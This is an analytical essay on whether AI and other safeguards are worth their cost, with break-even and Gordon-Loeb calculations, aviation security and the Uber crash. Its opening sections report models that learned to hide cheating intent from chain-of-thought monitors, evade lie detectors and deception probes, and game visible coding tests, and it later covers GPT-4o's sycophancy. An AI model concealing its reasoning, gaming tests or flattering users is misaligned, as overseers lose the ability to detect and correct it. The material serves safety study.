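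This matches the order of events in Hochberg's model, where a penalty works at first and fails later. The same experiments also suggest why hiding the intent was worthwhile. Ghosh reports that a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only actions and outputs. If hiding the intent leaves a monitor with only the actions and outputs, it is worthwhile whenever it reduces the expected gain by less than 0.35 of a reward. Baker and colleagues did not measure that reduction, so their results are consistent with Hochberg's model but don't confirm it.

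Other penalties have worked. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to penalise cheating in coding tasks during training, which prevented both the cheating and the wider misbehaviour that otherwise followed, though the cheats were blatant and easy to detect. Cundy and Gleave penalised answers that a lie detector flagged. Models trained with an inaccurate detector learned to evade it and deceived in more than 85% of their responses, while those trained with a more accurate one answered honestly. In both studies the outcome depended on how often the monitor caught the misbehaviour, as Hochberg's second condition implies.

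Larger penalties also helped in the biggest set of training runs that Hochberg examined, from *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026). They rewarded models for passing a visible coding test, kept further tests hidden, and penalised models when a probe detected signs of deception. Hochberg counted the runs in which the share of solutions that passed the visible test exceeded the share that passed all the tests by more than 30 percentage points:

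| Size of the penalty | Runs with a large gap |
|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

These figures are evidence against dropping such penalties altogether, but a developer could not have used the probe's score alone to pick out the good runs. Of 266 runs, 119 ended with a low score, and 75 of those had a gap of more than ten points. Hochberg then also required a low score from the same probe when it read the final model's answers through a copy of the original, untrained model. That left 67 runs, and the hidden tests showed that 33 of them still had a gap of more than ten points.

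OpenAI chooses not to penalise some of the misbehaviour it detects, because a penalty might select for concealment. Hochberg, citing OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), reports that samples flagged by the company's misalignment monitors keep their rewards and stay in training. In the example, this policy gives the agent the same payoffs as before the penalty. The agent cheats overtly because concealment would only lower its payoff by 0.05, and the monitor flags 18 of the 20 cheats instead of six.

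Under this policy the monitor can still detect cheating, but the model is still rewarded for it, so the policy makes sense only if the developer uses the flags to fix the tasks. It also makes the developer look worse than a rival that penalised every flag, which might report a third as many cheats even if its models cheated just as much. OpenAI doesn't apply the policy everywhere, since it is also expanding the graders that judge how a model completed its task. If these graders lower the reward for detected misbehaviour, they impose the kind of penalty Hochberg analyses.

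Leaving the rewards alone may not keep models easy to monitor for long. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and that more capable base models can do more without written reasoning. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

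### A penalty for drifting from the original model

An older penalty discourages gaming without using a monitor. Developers often train a chatbot by scoring its answers with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate them. After enough training, the chatbot produces answers that the reward model overrates. To limit this, developers deduct more reward the further the chatbot's behaviour moves from that of the original chatbot. They measure this drift as a KL divergence, which grows as the two versions differ more in how likely they are to give particular answers.

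In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether this deduction helps. They used one large reward model to represent people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then trained chatbots on the smaller models' scores and measured the true reward with the large one. At a given amount of drift, the penalty raised the chatbots' scores from the smaller reward models but did not measurably improve the true reward. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

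This is better evidence against a safeguard than a drop in a benchmark score, because the researchers measured what the penalty was supposed to protect. They set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warned that the result might depend heavily on their settings.

The drift penalty may still help keep models from learning to evade a detector. The models that Cundy and Gleave trained against a lie detector also answered honestly when they were held closer to the original model. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, all 33 runs that passed both of Hochberg's checks despite a gap of more than ten points had a weak drift penalty or none. A model that can't move far from its starting point may have less room to learn evasion. Gao and colleagues' experiment had no detector, so it couldn't have measured this benefit.

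### Credit for admitting uncertainty

Benchmarks can also score honesty as failure when nobody is cheating. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make up answers partly because most tests reward guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so an unsure model can raise its score by guessing but can't lower it.

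Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores 76 on average. If a penalty in training makes it answer "I don't know" to the other 30, it scores 70, so the penalty seems to have made the model worse. Unlike the 20 points from cheating, the six points from guessing are for correct answers, but they come with an average of 24 wrong answers that a user can't tell apart from the right ones.

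Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and set the penalty for wrong answers accordingly. If the required confidence is t, each wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, so a guess breaks even on average when its chance of being right is t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. The guessing model, with 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, then scores 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, while the honest one still scores 70.

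OpenAI published a real example alongside the paper, from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. If only correct answers count, the older model scores two points higher. If each error loses one point, which corresponds to a required confidence of 50%, the older model scores −51 and the newer one −4.

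Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that developers should change how these benchmarks are scored, because adding a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence while the others still rewarded guessing.

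## Deciding how much a safeguard is worth

Fairer scoring gives a company a more accurate measure of a safeguard's drawbacks in ordinary use. To decide whether to accept them, the company has to compare them with the losses the safeguard prevents, usually without knowing how often the safeguard will be needed.

### How likely an attempt has to be

Setting V to zero in the value formula gives the break-even probability for the coding agent's monitor:

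p = C ÷ (s × L) = $70,000 ÷ (0.8 × $5 million) = 1.75%

The monitor is worth its cost if attempts come more often than about once in 57 years. Changing one input at a time gives different answers:

| Change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1.75% |
| A successful attempt costs $1 million | 8.75% |
| A successful attempt costs $20 million | 0.44% |
| The monitor stops every attempt | 1.4% |
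| Staff respond in time to only 29% of attempts | 4.8% |
| The number of false alarms halves | 1.1% |
| The agent also fails 10,000 more tasks, at $5 each | 3.0% |

Even a perfect monitor would lower the break-even probability only to 1.4%, so the company would gain little by improving on the 80% detection rate. Slow responses are a bigger concern because they nearly triple that probability. The last row applies if the small drop in completed tasks in the paired test was real rather than chance, which would add $50,000 a year to the benign cost. The company might therefore learn more from running more normal tasks than from staging more attacks.

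The break-even probability would be 41% if all three inputs took their worst values in the table, and 0.2% if they took their best. The cost can also fall quickly, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, so an old decision against a safeguard may no longer be right.

The company could instead guess p and calculate V, but its managers might never agree on a guess. With a break-even probability, they only have to agree on whether the real probability is above or below it. A manager who puts the yearly chance of an attempt at 3% and one who puts it at 30% would both keep the monitor.

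The company can judge whether 1.75% is credible by looking at similar companies. Among 200 of them, that rate would produce three or four attempts a year. If none of the 200 had an attempt in a year, and all would have noticed one, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 1.5%, and the monitor would not be worth its cost. The pooled record is weaker evidence if many of the companies use the same model, because one new attack could work on all of them next year.

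The company can also use this calculation to find how effective the monitor must be. If it is confident that the chance of an attempt is 5% a year, the monitor has to stop only 28% of attempts to pay for itself.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government required airlines to install hardened cockpit doors and greatly expanded the air marshal service, which puts armed officers on some flights. *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (Stewart and Mueller, 2008) compares the two measures' cost per life saved. The comparison covers only repeats of the 2001 attacks, in which hijackers take over an airliner and crash it into a target.

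They assumed that without the new security measures there would be one such attack every ten years, or about 300 deaths a year, and that the measures together would prevent all of them. They credited half of the reduction to security before boarding and split the other half equally among the doors, the marshals, and resistance by crew and passengers, or 16.67% each. But they estimated only a 10% chance that a hijacked flight would have a marshal aboard, which reduced the marshals' share to 1.67%.

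| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Reduction in risk | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

US regulators typically accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors pass easily and the marshals fail.

The equal shares are a judgement and the attack rate is based on a single day, but the conclusion would hold even if both were far off. The doors would cost less than $10 million per life saved even if they reduced the risk by only 1.33%, while the marshals would have to reduce it by 30% to meet the same limit. Even if marshals were the only measure that worked, they would cost $30 million per life saved at their assumed coverage.

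The ranking doesn't depend on the attack rate. Marshals cost 22.5 times as much as doors and save a tenth as many lives, so each life they save costs 225 times as much. If attacks came once a century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved and the marshals $1.8 billion. A company can therefore find out which of two safeguards against the same attack is the better buy without knowing how often attackers will try.

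The main argument for air marshals is that they might deter attacks on all flights, because hijackers don't know which ones have marshals. Marshals had made 59 arrests since 2001, none related to terrorism, but this is weak evidence against using marshals for the same reason that an empty log is weak evidence against a monitor. Stewart and Mueller expect the deterrent effect to be limited because marshals cover so few flights, but they had no measurement of it.

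Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, repeated the exercise as a break-even analysis, assuming a loss of $50 billion per successful attack. This time they assumed the doors were already in place and asked what three further measures would add, including a secondary barrier (a light gate that blocks the way to the cockpit while its door is open in flight) and a programme that lets volunteer pilots carry guns.

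| Measure | Yearly cost | Extra plots stopped, out of 100 | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 | One plot in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 | One plot in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 | 2.4 plots a year |

These rates are easy to misread because they include plots that other security would already stop, which by their estimate is 93 of every 100. Of the plots that get past everything else, marshals would stop one in ten, and they would break even at about one such plot every four years. That sounds much less damning than 2.4 a year, though it describes nearly the same situation. As with s in the paired test, the figure depends on which attempts it counts.

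### How much to spend

The company can choose how much to monitor. It could check only some commands, or pay for a second check on the riskiest ones. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) introduced the standard model of how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information.

The firm faces an attack with probability t and loses λ dollars if it succeeds. The vulnerability v is the chance that an attack succeeds with the protection the firm already has. If the firm spends a further z dollars, that chance falls to S(z, v). The net benefit of the spending is

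(v − S(z, v)) × t × λ − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a successful attack by less than the one before. This is plausible because a sensible firm buys the most effective protection first. The net benefit is highest when the last dollar spent averts exactly one dollar of expected loss, because each dollar after that averts less than it costs.

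Suppose the coding company has a 10% chance of facing an attempt each year and every attempt succeeds without a monitor, so the expected loss is $500,000 a year. Suppose also that spending z dollars on monitoring lets through a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + z ÷ 17,500) of attempts. Spending $70,000 then lets through 20%, as before.

| Yearly spending | Attempts that succeed | Expected loss | Loss plus spending |
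|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $17,500 | 50% | $250,000 | $267,500 |
| $35,000 | 33% | $167,000 | $202,000 |
| $70,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $170,000 |
| $140,000 | 11% | $56,000 | $196,000 |

Spending the first $17,500 averts $250,000 of expected loss. Raising spending from $70,000 to $140,000 averts only another $44,000, which is less than the extra $70,000 spent, so the company should stop at about $76,000.

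A safeguard that breaks even may be worth shrinking rather than removing. If the chance of an attempt is only 1.75%, the $70,000 monitor breaks even. The best amount to spend at that rate is about $22,000, which would stop 55% of attempts and leave the company $27,000 a year better off than with no monitor.

Gordon and Loeb worked out the best spending for two families of functions:

S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

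α and β describe how effective the spending is. For both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra protection. The $76,000 in the example is 15% of that loss.

They also found that it isn't always best to spend the most on protecting the most vulnerable information. With the second family, very vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. In one of their examples, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%.

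A higher risk can also justify less spending, if protection is so effective that a little is enough. In an example in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a company adds protection to each database $1 million at a time, until the next million would reduce the expected loss by less than $1 million. By the example's formulas, it spends $4 million on a $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach, but only $3 million on an equally valuable one with an 80% chance.

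The 37% limit, which people often quote as a general rule, holds only for some functions. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every function that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He constructed functions that meet all the conditions but for which it is worth spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, on how smoothly the returns diminish, the share came arbitrarily close to 100%. In his examples, a fixed sum removes the threat almost completely, so it can be worth spending nearly the whole expected loss to remove it.

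The limit also assumes that the company can buy protection in any amount, with no fixed cost. If a vendor sells the monitor only as a $70,000 package, and it averts 80% of the expected loss, the company should buy it whenever that loss exceeds $87,500, and could reasonably spend up to 80% of the loss. The company can't use 37% as a ceiling without knowing how its own returns diminish, but it can still estimate how much loss the next dollar would avert.

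### Which alarms to review

Most of the monitor's benign cost is the $50 of staff time for each alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule for such decisions, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, m the loss that a review would avert if it is, and r the cost of the review. Ignoring the alarm costs q × m on average and reviewing it costs r, so the company should review it if

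q × m > r, or q > r ÷ m

If a review averts the full $5 million, the threshold is $50 ÷ $5 million, or one in 100,000. Even an alarm with a 99.998% chance of being false is worth opening, because its one-in-50,000 chance of being real is twice the threshold.

At the break-even rate of attempts, about one alarm in 71,000 is real, so the average review averts $70. That is $20 more than it costs, and across 1,000 alarms the difference pays the $20,000 for running the monitor. But the average hides large differences. Suppose the monitor gives each alarm a score, with these invented results:

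| Score | Alarms a year | Share of the real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Loss averted per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | $490 |
| Medium | 300 | 25% | 1 in 86,000 | $58 |
| Low | 600 | 5% | 1 in 857,000 | $6 |

At the break-even probability of 1.75%, the company spends $30,000 a year reviewing the low-scoring alarms and prevents $3,500 in expected losses by doing so. If it lets those commands run without review, the monitor stops 76% of attempts instead of 80%, but its annual cost falls to $40,000. The break-even probability then drops to 1.05%, and at a probability of 1.75% the monitor is worth a net $26,500 a year instead of nothing.

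Reviewing only the high-scoring alarms would lower the break-even probability further, to 0.89%. But at the same rate of attempts, the monitor would be worth only $24,000, because reviewing the medium-scoring alarms prevents slightly more in losses than it costs. The cheapest version of a safeguard can therefore have the lowest break-even probability without being the most valuable.

Some alarms are too urgent to wait for a review. Doctors face a similar choice between withholding a treatment, ordering a test, and treating at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for choosing among these options. Suppose the company's reviewers arrive too late in 30% of real cases, and wrongly stopping a task costs $500. A review then averts an average loss of $3.5 million in a real case, so the company should review alarms with more than a one in 70,000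 chance of being real. Stopping the agent at once costs about $450 more than a review but averts another $1.5 million in a real case. The company should therefore stop the agent before reviewing the alarm if the chance that it is real is above about one in 3,300.

A fixed review budget changes which alarms get reviewed. If the staff have time for only 200 reviews a year, they should rank alarms by the loss that a review would avert and work down the list, which covers all 100 high-scoring alarms and 100 of the medium-scoring ones. The other 200 medium-scoring alarms go unreviewed, which is a reason to increase the budget, since each of those reviews would cost $50 and avert $58 in losses.

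If attempts became ten times as common, even the low-scoring alarms would be valuable enough to read, at $58 each. A company that paid per review would read all 1,000. A company with a fixed staff would still read the same 200 and ignore some alarms worth $583 each. It would need to know p to decide how many more reviewers to hire, but not to choose which 200 alarms to read, because a higher p raises the value of every alarm in the same proportion.

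The ranking has to include the size of the loss as well as its likelihood. An alarm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a $20,000 loss is worth $20, while one with a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a $5 million loss is worth $100. The staff should also read a small random sample of the low-scoring alarms, or they will never find out whether attackers have learned to get low scores.

Setting the budget by the year may also be a mistake, because attacks often come in bursts. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends Gordon and Loeb's model to attacks that each make another more likely for a while. In the paper's numerical tests, spending that responded to attacks did significantly better than spending at a fixed rate. The coding company could likewise read more of its alarms for a few weeks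 after an attempt.

### Comparing safeguards together

A safeguard can pass a break-even test and still be a poor use of money if something cheaper prevents the same losses. Suppose the company could also take away the agent's right to delete most production data, which would stop 60% of attempts for $5,000 a year. Offline backups would cost $15,000 and reduce the loss from a successful attempt by 80%. Assume that the three safeguards work independently and that the company adds them in order of loss averted per dollar:

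| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Loss averted per attempt, if alone | Break-even if alone | Loss averted per attempt, if added in this order | Break-even in this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted deletion rights | $5,000 | $3 million | 0.17% | $3 million | 0.17% |
| Offline backups | $15,000 | $4 million | 0.38% | $1.6 million | 0.94% |
| Monitor | $70,000 | $4 million | 1.75% | $320,000 | 22% |

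If the chance of an attempt is 5% a year, all three safeguards appear worth their cost when the company assesses each one separately. But once the company has the first two, an attempt causes an average loss of only $400,000, and the monitor is no longer worth $70,000. Separate assessments would count the same prevented loss three times.

Stewart and Mueller found a similar overlap in aviation. With secondary barriers in place and twice as many armed pilots, cutting the air marshals' budget by three-quarters would save $900 million a year and let through about one more plot in 1,000. In a later paper, they found that other measures, such as canine teams, were worth their cost, but air marshals again were not.

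The case for the monitor is stronger if it also prevents losses that the cheaper safeguards don't. For example, a backup can restore a deleted database but can't undo the theft of its data. The company should therefore list the kinds of harm separately and add up the harm each safeguard averts. For a safeguard against misuse, it can use the uplift model's estimate of the harm averted. It also needs evidence that the cheaper safeguards work, since ordinary use doesn't show whether a backup can be restored.

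### Guessed probabilities

Critics of these calculations object that the probabilities are made up and that putting them in a formula makes them look like measurements. This objection is fair when someone reports a single value for V, but weaker when they report a range and state their assumptions.

Suppose the company's managers can agree only that the chance of an attempt is between 0.5% and 10% a year. The original monitor loses $50,000 a year if the chance is 0.5% and gains $330,000 if it is 10%. The managers therefore can't tell from the calculation whether to keep it, although wrongly removing it could cost much more than wrongly keeping it. If the company stops reviewing low-scoring alarms, the monitor loses only $21,000 at 0.5% and gains $340,000 at 10%, so the change leaves the company better off whatever the chance is within that range.

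Stewart and Mueller admit that their own estimates are uncertain and subjective, but reply that anyone can question a stated assumption and try another. Without a calculation, the company would still be acting on a belief about the probability, but nobody could see what it was. Stewart and Mueller also tried to favour the measures they were judging, so that if a measure still failed, the result would be more convincing.

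People can still choose assumptions that give the answer they want, even when they have to state them. The company can make this harder by writing down its ranges before anyone calculates the result, and by asking someone who neither owns the monitor nor pays for it to estimate the loss.

### Rare losses that dominate the sum

Suppose someone adds to the estimate a one in 10,000 chance each year that the agent causes a $2 billion disaster, and assumes the monitor would stop 80% of those too. The monitor's expected benefit rises by $160,000 a year, more than twice its cost. If the chance is one in a million, the increase is only $1,600. Nobody at the company can tell which probability is closer to the truth, yet the choice determines whether the monitor appears worth its cost. Almost any safeguard would appear worthwhile if the assumed disaster were large enough. The 80% is also doubtful here,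 because the company measured it on ordinary attempts.

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because it assumes a risk-neutral firm, one that treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million the same as a certain loss of $50,000. They consider this unrealistic when the loss is immense. Stewart and Mueller reply that governments and large corporations can absorb losses that would ruin an individual, and that governments normally decide by expected value. Their argument is reasonable for a government facing a $50 billion loss, but it doesn't apply to a company that would go bankrupt or to anyone facing a loss that no institution could absorb.

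The company can calculate the monitor's value with and without counting the disaster. If the monitor is worth its cost without counting it, nobody has to argue about the disaster's tiny probability. If not, the company can set a minimum requirement outside the budget, which it must meet before comparing safeguards by harm averted per dollar. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer sets a maximum level of risk in advance and does not deploy a system whose estimated risk exceeds it.

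A limit on risk still requires an estimate of the risk, so for the rarest disasters it may be better to require something that staff can check. The company could forbid the agent to touch production data unless someone has restored a backup within the past month, or require staff to stop nine out of ten planted attacks in time. The company should calculate what each requirement costs. If one costs $200,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $2 billion loss by one in 100,000, the company is paying ten times the expected loss it averts, though it may have good reason to.

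### Attackers who go elsewhere

The value formula assumes that attackers give up once the monitor stops them, but they may try something else. If half of the attackers the monitor stops succeed by another route, s falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the break-even probability doubles to 3.5%. The cockpit doors have the same weakness. They do little against a bomb, so the figure of $800,000 per life doesn't account for hijackers who switch to bombing.

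Stewart and Mueller answer that many terrorists adapt poorly. They cite research on militants in Britain and Spain who planned badly, made mistakes and had limited ability to learn. This reply is much weaker for AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, because those agents learned from one another.

A better reply is to measure s for the whole system. The red team should have the same goal as a real attacker, such as deleting the database, and be free to switch to an unmonitored route. The share of attempts that fail because of the monitor then accounts for attackers who switch. The test can't cover attackers who move on to another company. The monitor still prevents a loss for the first company in that case, but society may gain nothing.

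### When other people bear the loss

The $5 million figure covers only the company's own losses. If an incident would also cost its customers $15 million, the total loss is $20 million and the break-even probability falls to 0.44%. At a 1% chance of an attempt, the monitor costs the company $30,000 a year more than it saves, so a company that considers only its own finances will remove it, even though keeping it would make the company and its customers $90,000 a year better off in total.

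*Investing in Cybersecurity* adds outsiders' losses to the firm's own when calculating the best level of spending for society, but this calculation gives the firm no reason to spend the extra money. Customers can provide a reason by writing compensation into their contracts, courts by imposing liability, and regulators by setting a minimum requirement. Liability works badly for the largest losses, because a company with $50 million can't pay for a $2 billion disaster. A one in 10,000 chance of that disaster adds only $4,000 a year to the monitor's value if the company counts just its own losses, compared with $160,000 if it counts everyone's.

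A safeguard can also burden people outside the organization that runs it, even when there is no attack. When Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block a chemistry question, the chemist loses the answer. Airlines estimated that providing free seats for air marshals cost them $195 million a year in lost revenue. An estimate that includes the losses a safeguard prevents for customers should also subtract the work they lose because of it.

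## Why organisations remove safeguards, and when removal is justified

A company can calculate that a safeguard is worth its cost and remove it anyway. The monitor costs managers $70,000 a year in computing bills and interruptions to their teams' work, but nobody's accounts show the losses it prevents. If the chance of an attempt is 5% a year, the monitor saves an average of $200,000 a year. But a manager who removes it saves $70,000 a year and sees no attempt in 19 years out of 20. A manager who changes jobs after three years has an 86% chance of leaving before the first attempt.

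### Drifting towards an accident

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation as moving within a space that has three edges. Beyond one edge it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff try to avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Unless something counteracts them, both pressures move the organisation towards accidents.

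People are unlikely to notice this movement if the system has several layers of protection, because breaching one has no immediate visible effect. Rasmussen therefore expects such defences to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. His main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save time or money, and none could see how much safety margin the others had already used up.

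Rasmussen drew this theory largely from investigations of disasters, which can't show how many organisations cut the same corners without having an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a simulation, which shows that the pressures he describes are enough to cause it, but not how often they do so in real companies.

In more than a dozen case studies, Repenning and Sterman (2001, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*) found that companies under pressure cut maintenance and improvement work first. Output then rises, because people have more time for production and the machines don't break down right away. During this "grace period" the cut looks like a success.

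Managers can also draw the wrong lesson when skipping preventive work raises output. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager presses staff for six more hours of productive work a week. The staff find two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping maintenance, training and improvement. The manager sees only the six extra hours and concludes that the staff had been slacking. Companies also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects, so people who prevent failures are less likely to reach senior positions.

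Reversing the cuts raises costs before it brings benefits. When BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began a preventive maintenance programme in 1994, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Yet pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. At the chemical company Du Pont, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted a similar programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. Du Pont did not assign plants at random, so the better-run ones may have joined first.

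A company that removes a safeguard against a rare attack may never discover that this was a mistake, or may discover it only after losing its database. Managers who neglect a pump have a better chance of discovering their mistake, because the pump eventually breaks.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

The same incentives affect governments. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in each county in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the county's vote. One extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no measurable effect on votes.

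Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages for the projects the government chose to fund, so a dollar spent on the next project would probably prevent less damage.

Voters may ignore disaster preparedness partly because it pays them nothing directly, and not only because they can't see the damage it prevents. Relief spending won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, and not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris.

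Later research suggests that politicians may also underestimate voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study in which voters wanted more spending on both preparedness and relief, while legislators remained more willing to fund relief. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research suggesting that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, rather than experience with disasters. If that is right, publishing test results that show what a safeguard stops could help protect its budget.

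### Uber's suppressed brakes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-installed automatic emergency braking, and Uber's own driving software could also brake. Neither system braked hard before the collision.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), federal investigators said in their preliminary report that emergency braking was off under computer control to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives separate reasons for the two systems.

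Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over.

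When the one-second delay ended, the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked with the maximum force the software allowed as soon as the software detected the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph, by a simple calculation. That calculation ignores the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up.

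Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though not necessarily because the test car had braked suddenly.

Volvo's system was off for a different reason. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but it is strong evidence that turning the system off mattered.

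Both decisions left the human operator as the main protection, and Uber had weakened that protection too. It had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked video from the camera facing the operator. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving. In draft testimony to the Senate, the NTSB (2019) concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety.

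Uber's cars had driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, even that distance without a death can't rule out a rate of one death every 190,000 miles. Americans were then driving roughly 90 million miles per road death, so on this record the system could still have been hundreds of times as dangerous as ordinary driving.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored the operator's attention in real time, and let its software brake at maximum force to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. It also let Volvo's warning and braking systems work while its own software was driving. The companies could therefore have solved the incompatibility without leaving the braking system off.

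### How an update made ChatGPT a flatterer

Uber knowingly held back the brakes, but a company can also weaken a safeguard without deciding to. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with a combination of reward signals, which score answers in different ways. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

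Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer three points below a frank one, and each of three new signals scores it 1.2 points above the frank one. The frank answer still leads by 1.8 points with one new signal and by 0.6 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6 and training starts to favour flattery, which testing the signals one at a time would not reveal.

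OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial result was misleading, because people often like flattery, so a more sycophantic model can score higher. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

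OpenAI could see that something was wrong within two days of the full release, and it then took about a day to restore the previous version. Reversing a change this quickly limits the damage from a mistake only if the damage can be undone, and restoring Uber's brakes could not undo the crash.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it will let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. That should catch more problems of this kind, but it could also block good releases, since a feeling that something is wrong is hard to disprove. The company could check how reliable these doubts are by recording them before each release and counting how many turn out to be right.

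### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A company can also set a tripwire for itself, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it committed in a published policy to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published safety goals and risk reports.

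The argument resembles the earlier fraud example, in which the company's safeguards prevented no damage because attackers could use a rival's agent. It is strongest for harms that any leading model could cause, and weaker for harms from the developer's own systems, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment, because a pause would prevent those whatever rivals did.

Critics see the decision as evidence that companies abandon voluntary promises when keeping them hurts their business. A commitment to pause matters only when a company has something to lose by pausing, and competition creates that risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the decision, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

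The commitment may have been useful even though it never led to a pause, because it gave staff a reason to finish new protections before a pause became due. To compare the two policies, an outsider would need to know how much faster Anthropic prepared its safeguards under the old policy and whether a pause would have persuaded any rival to slow down, but nobody has measured either.

### Measures that nobody can argue away

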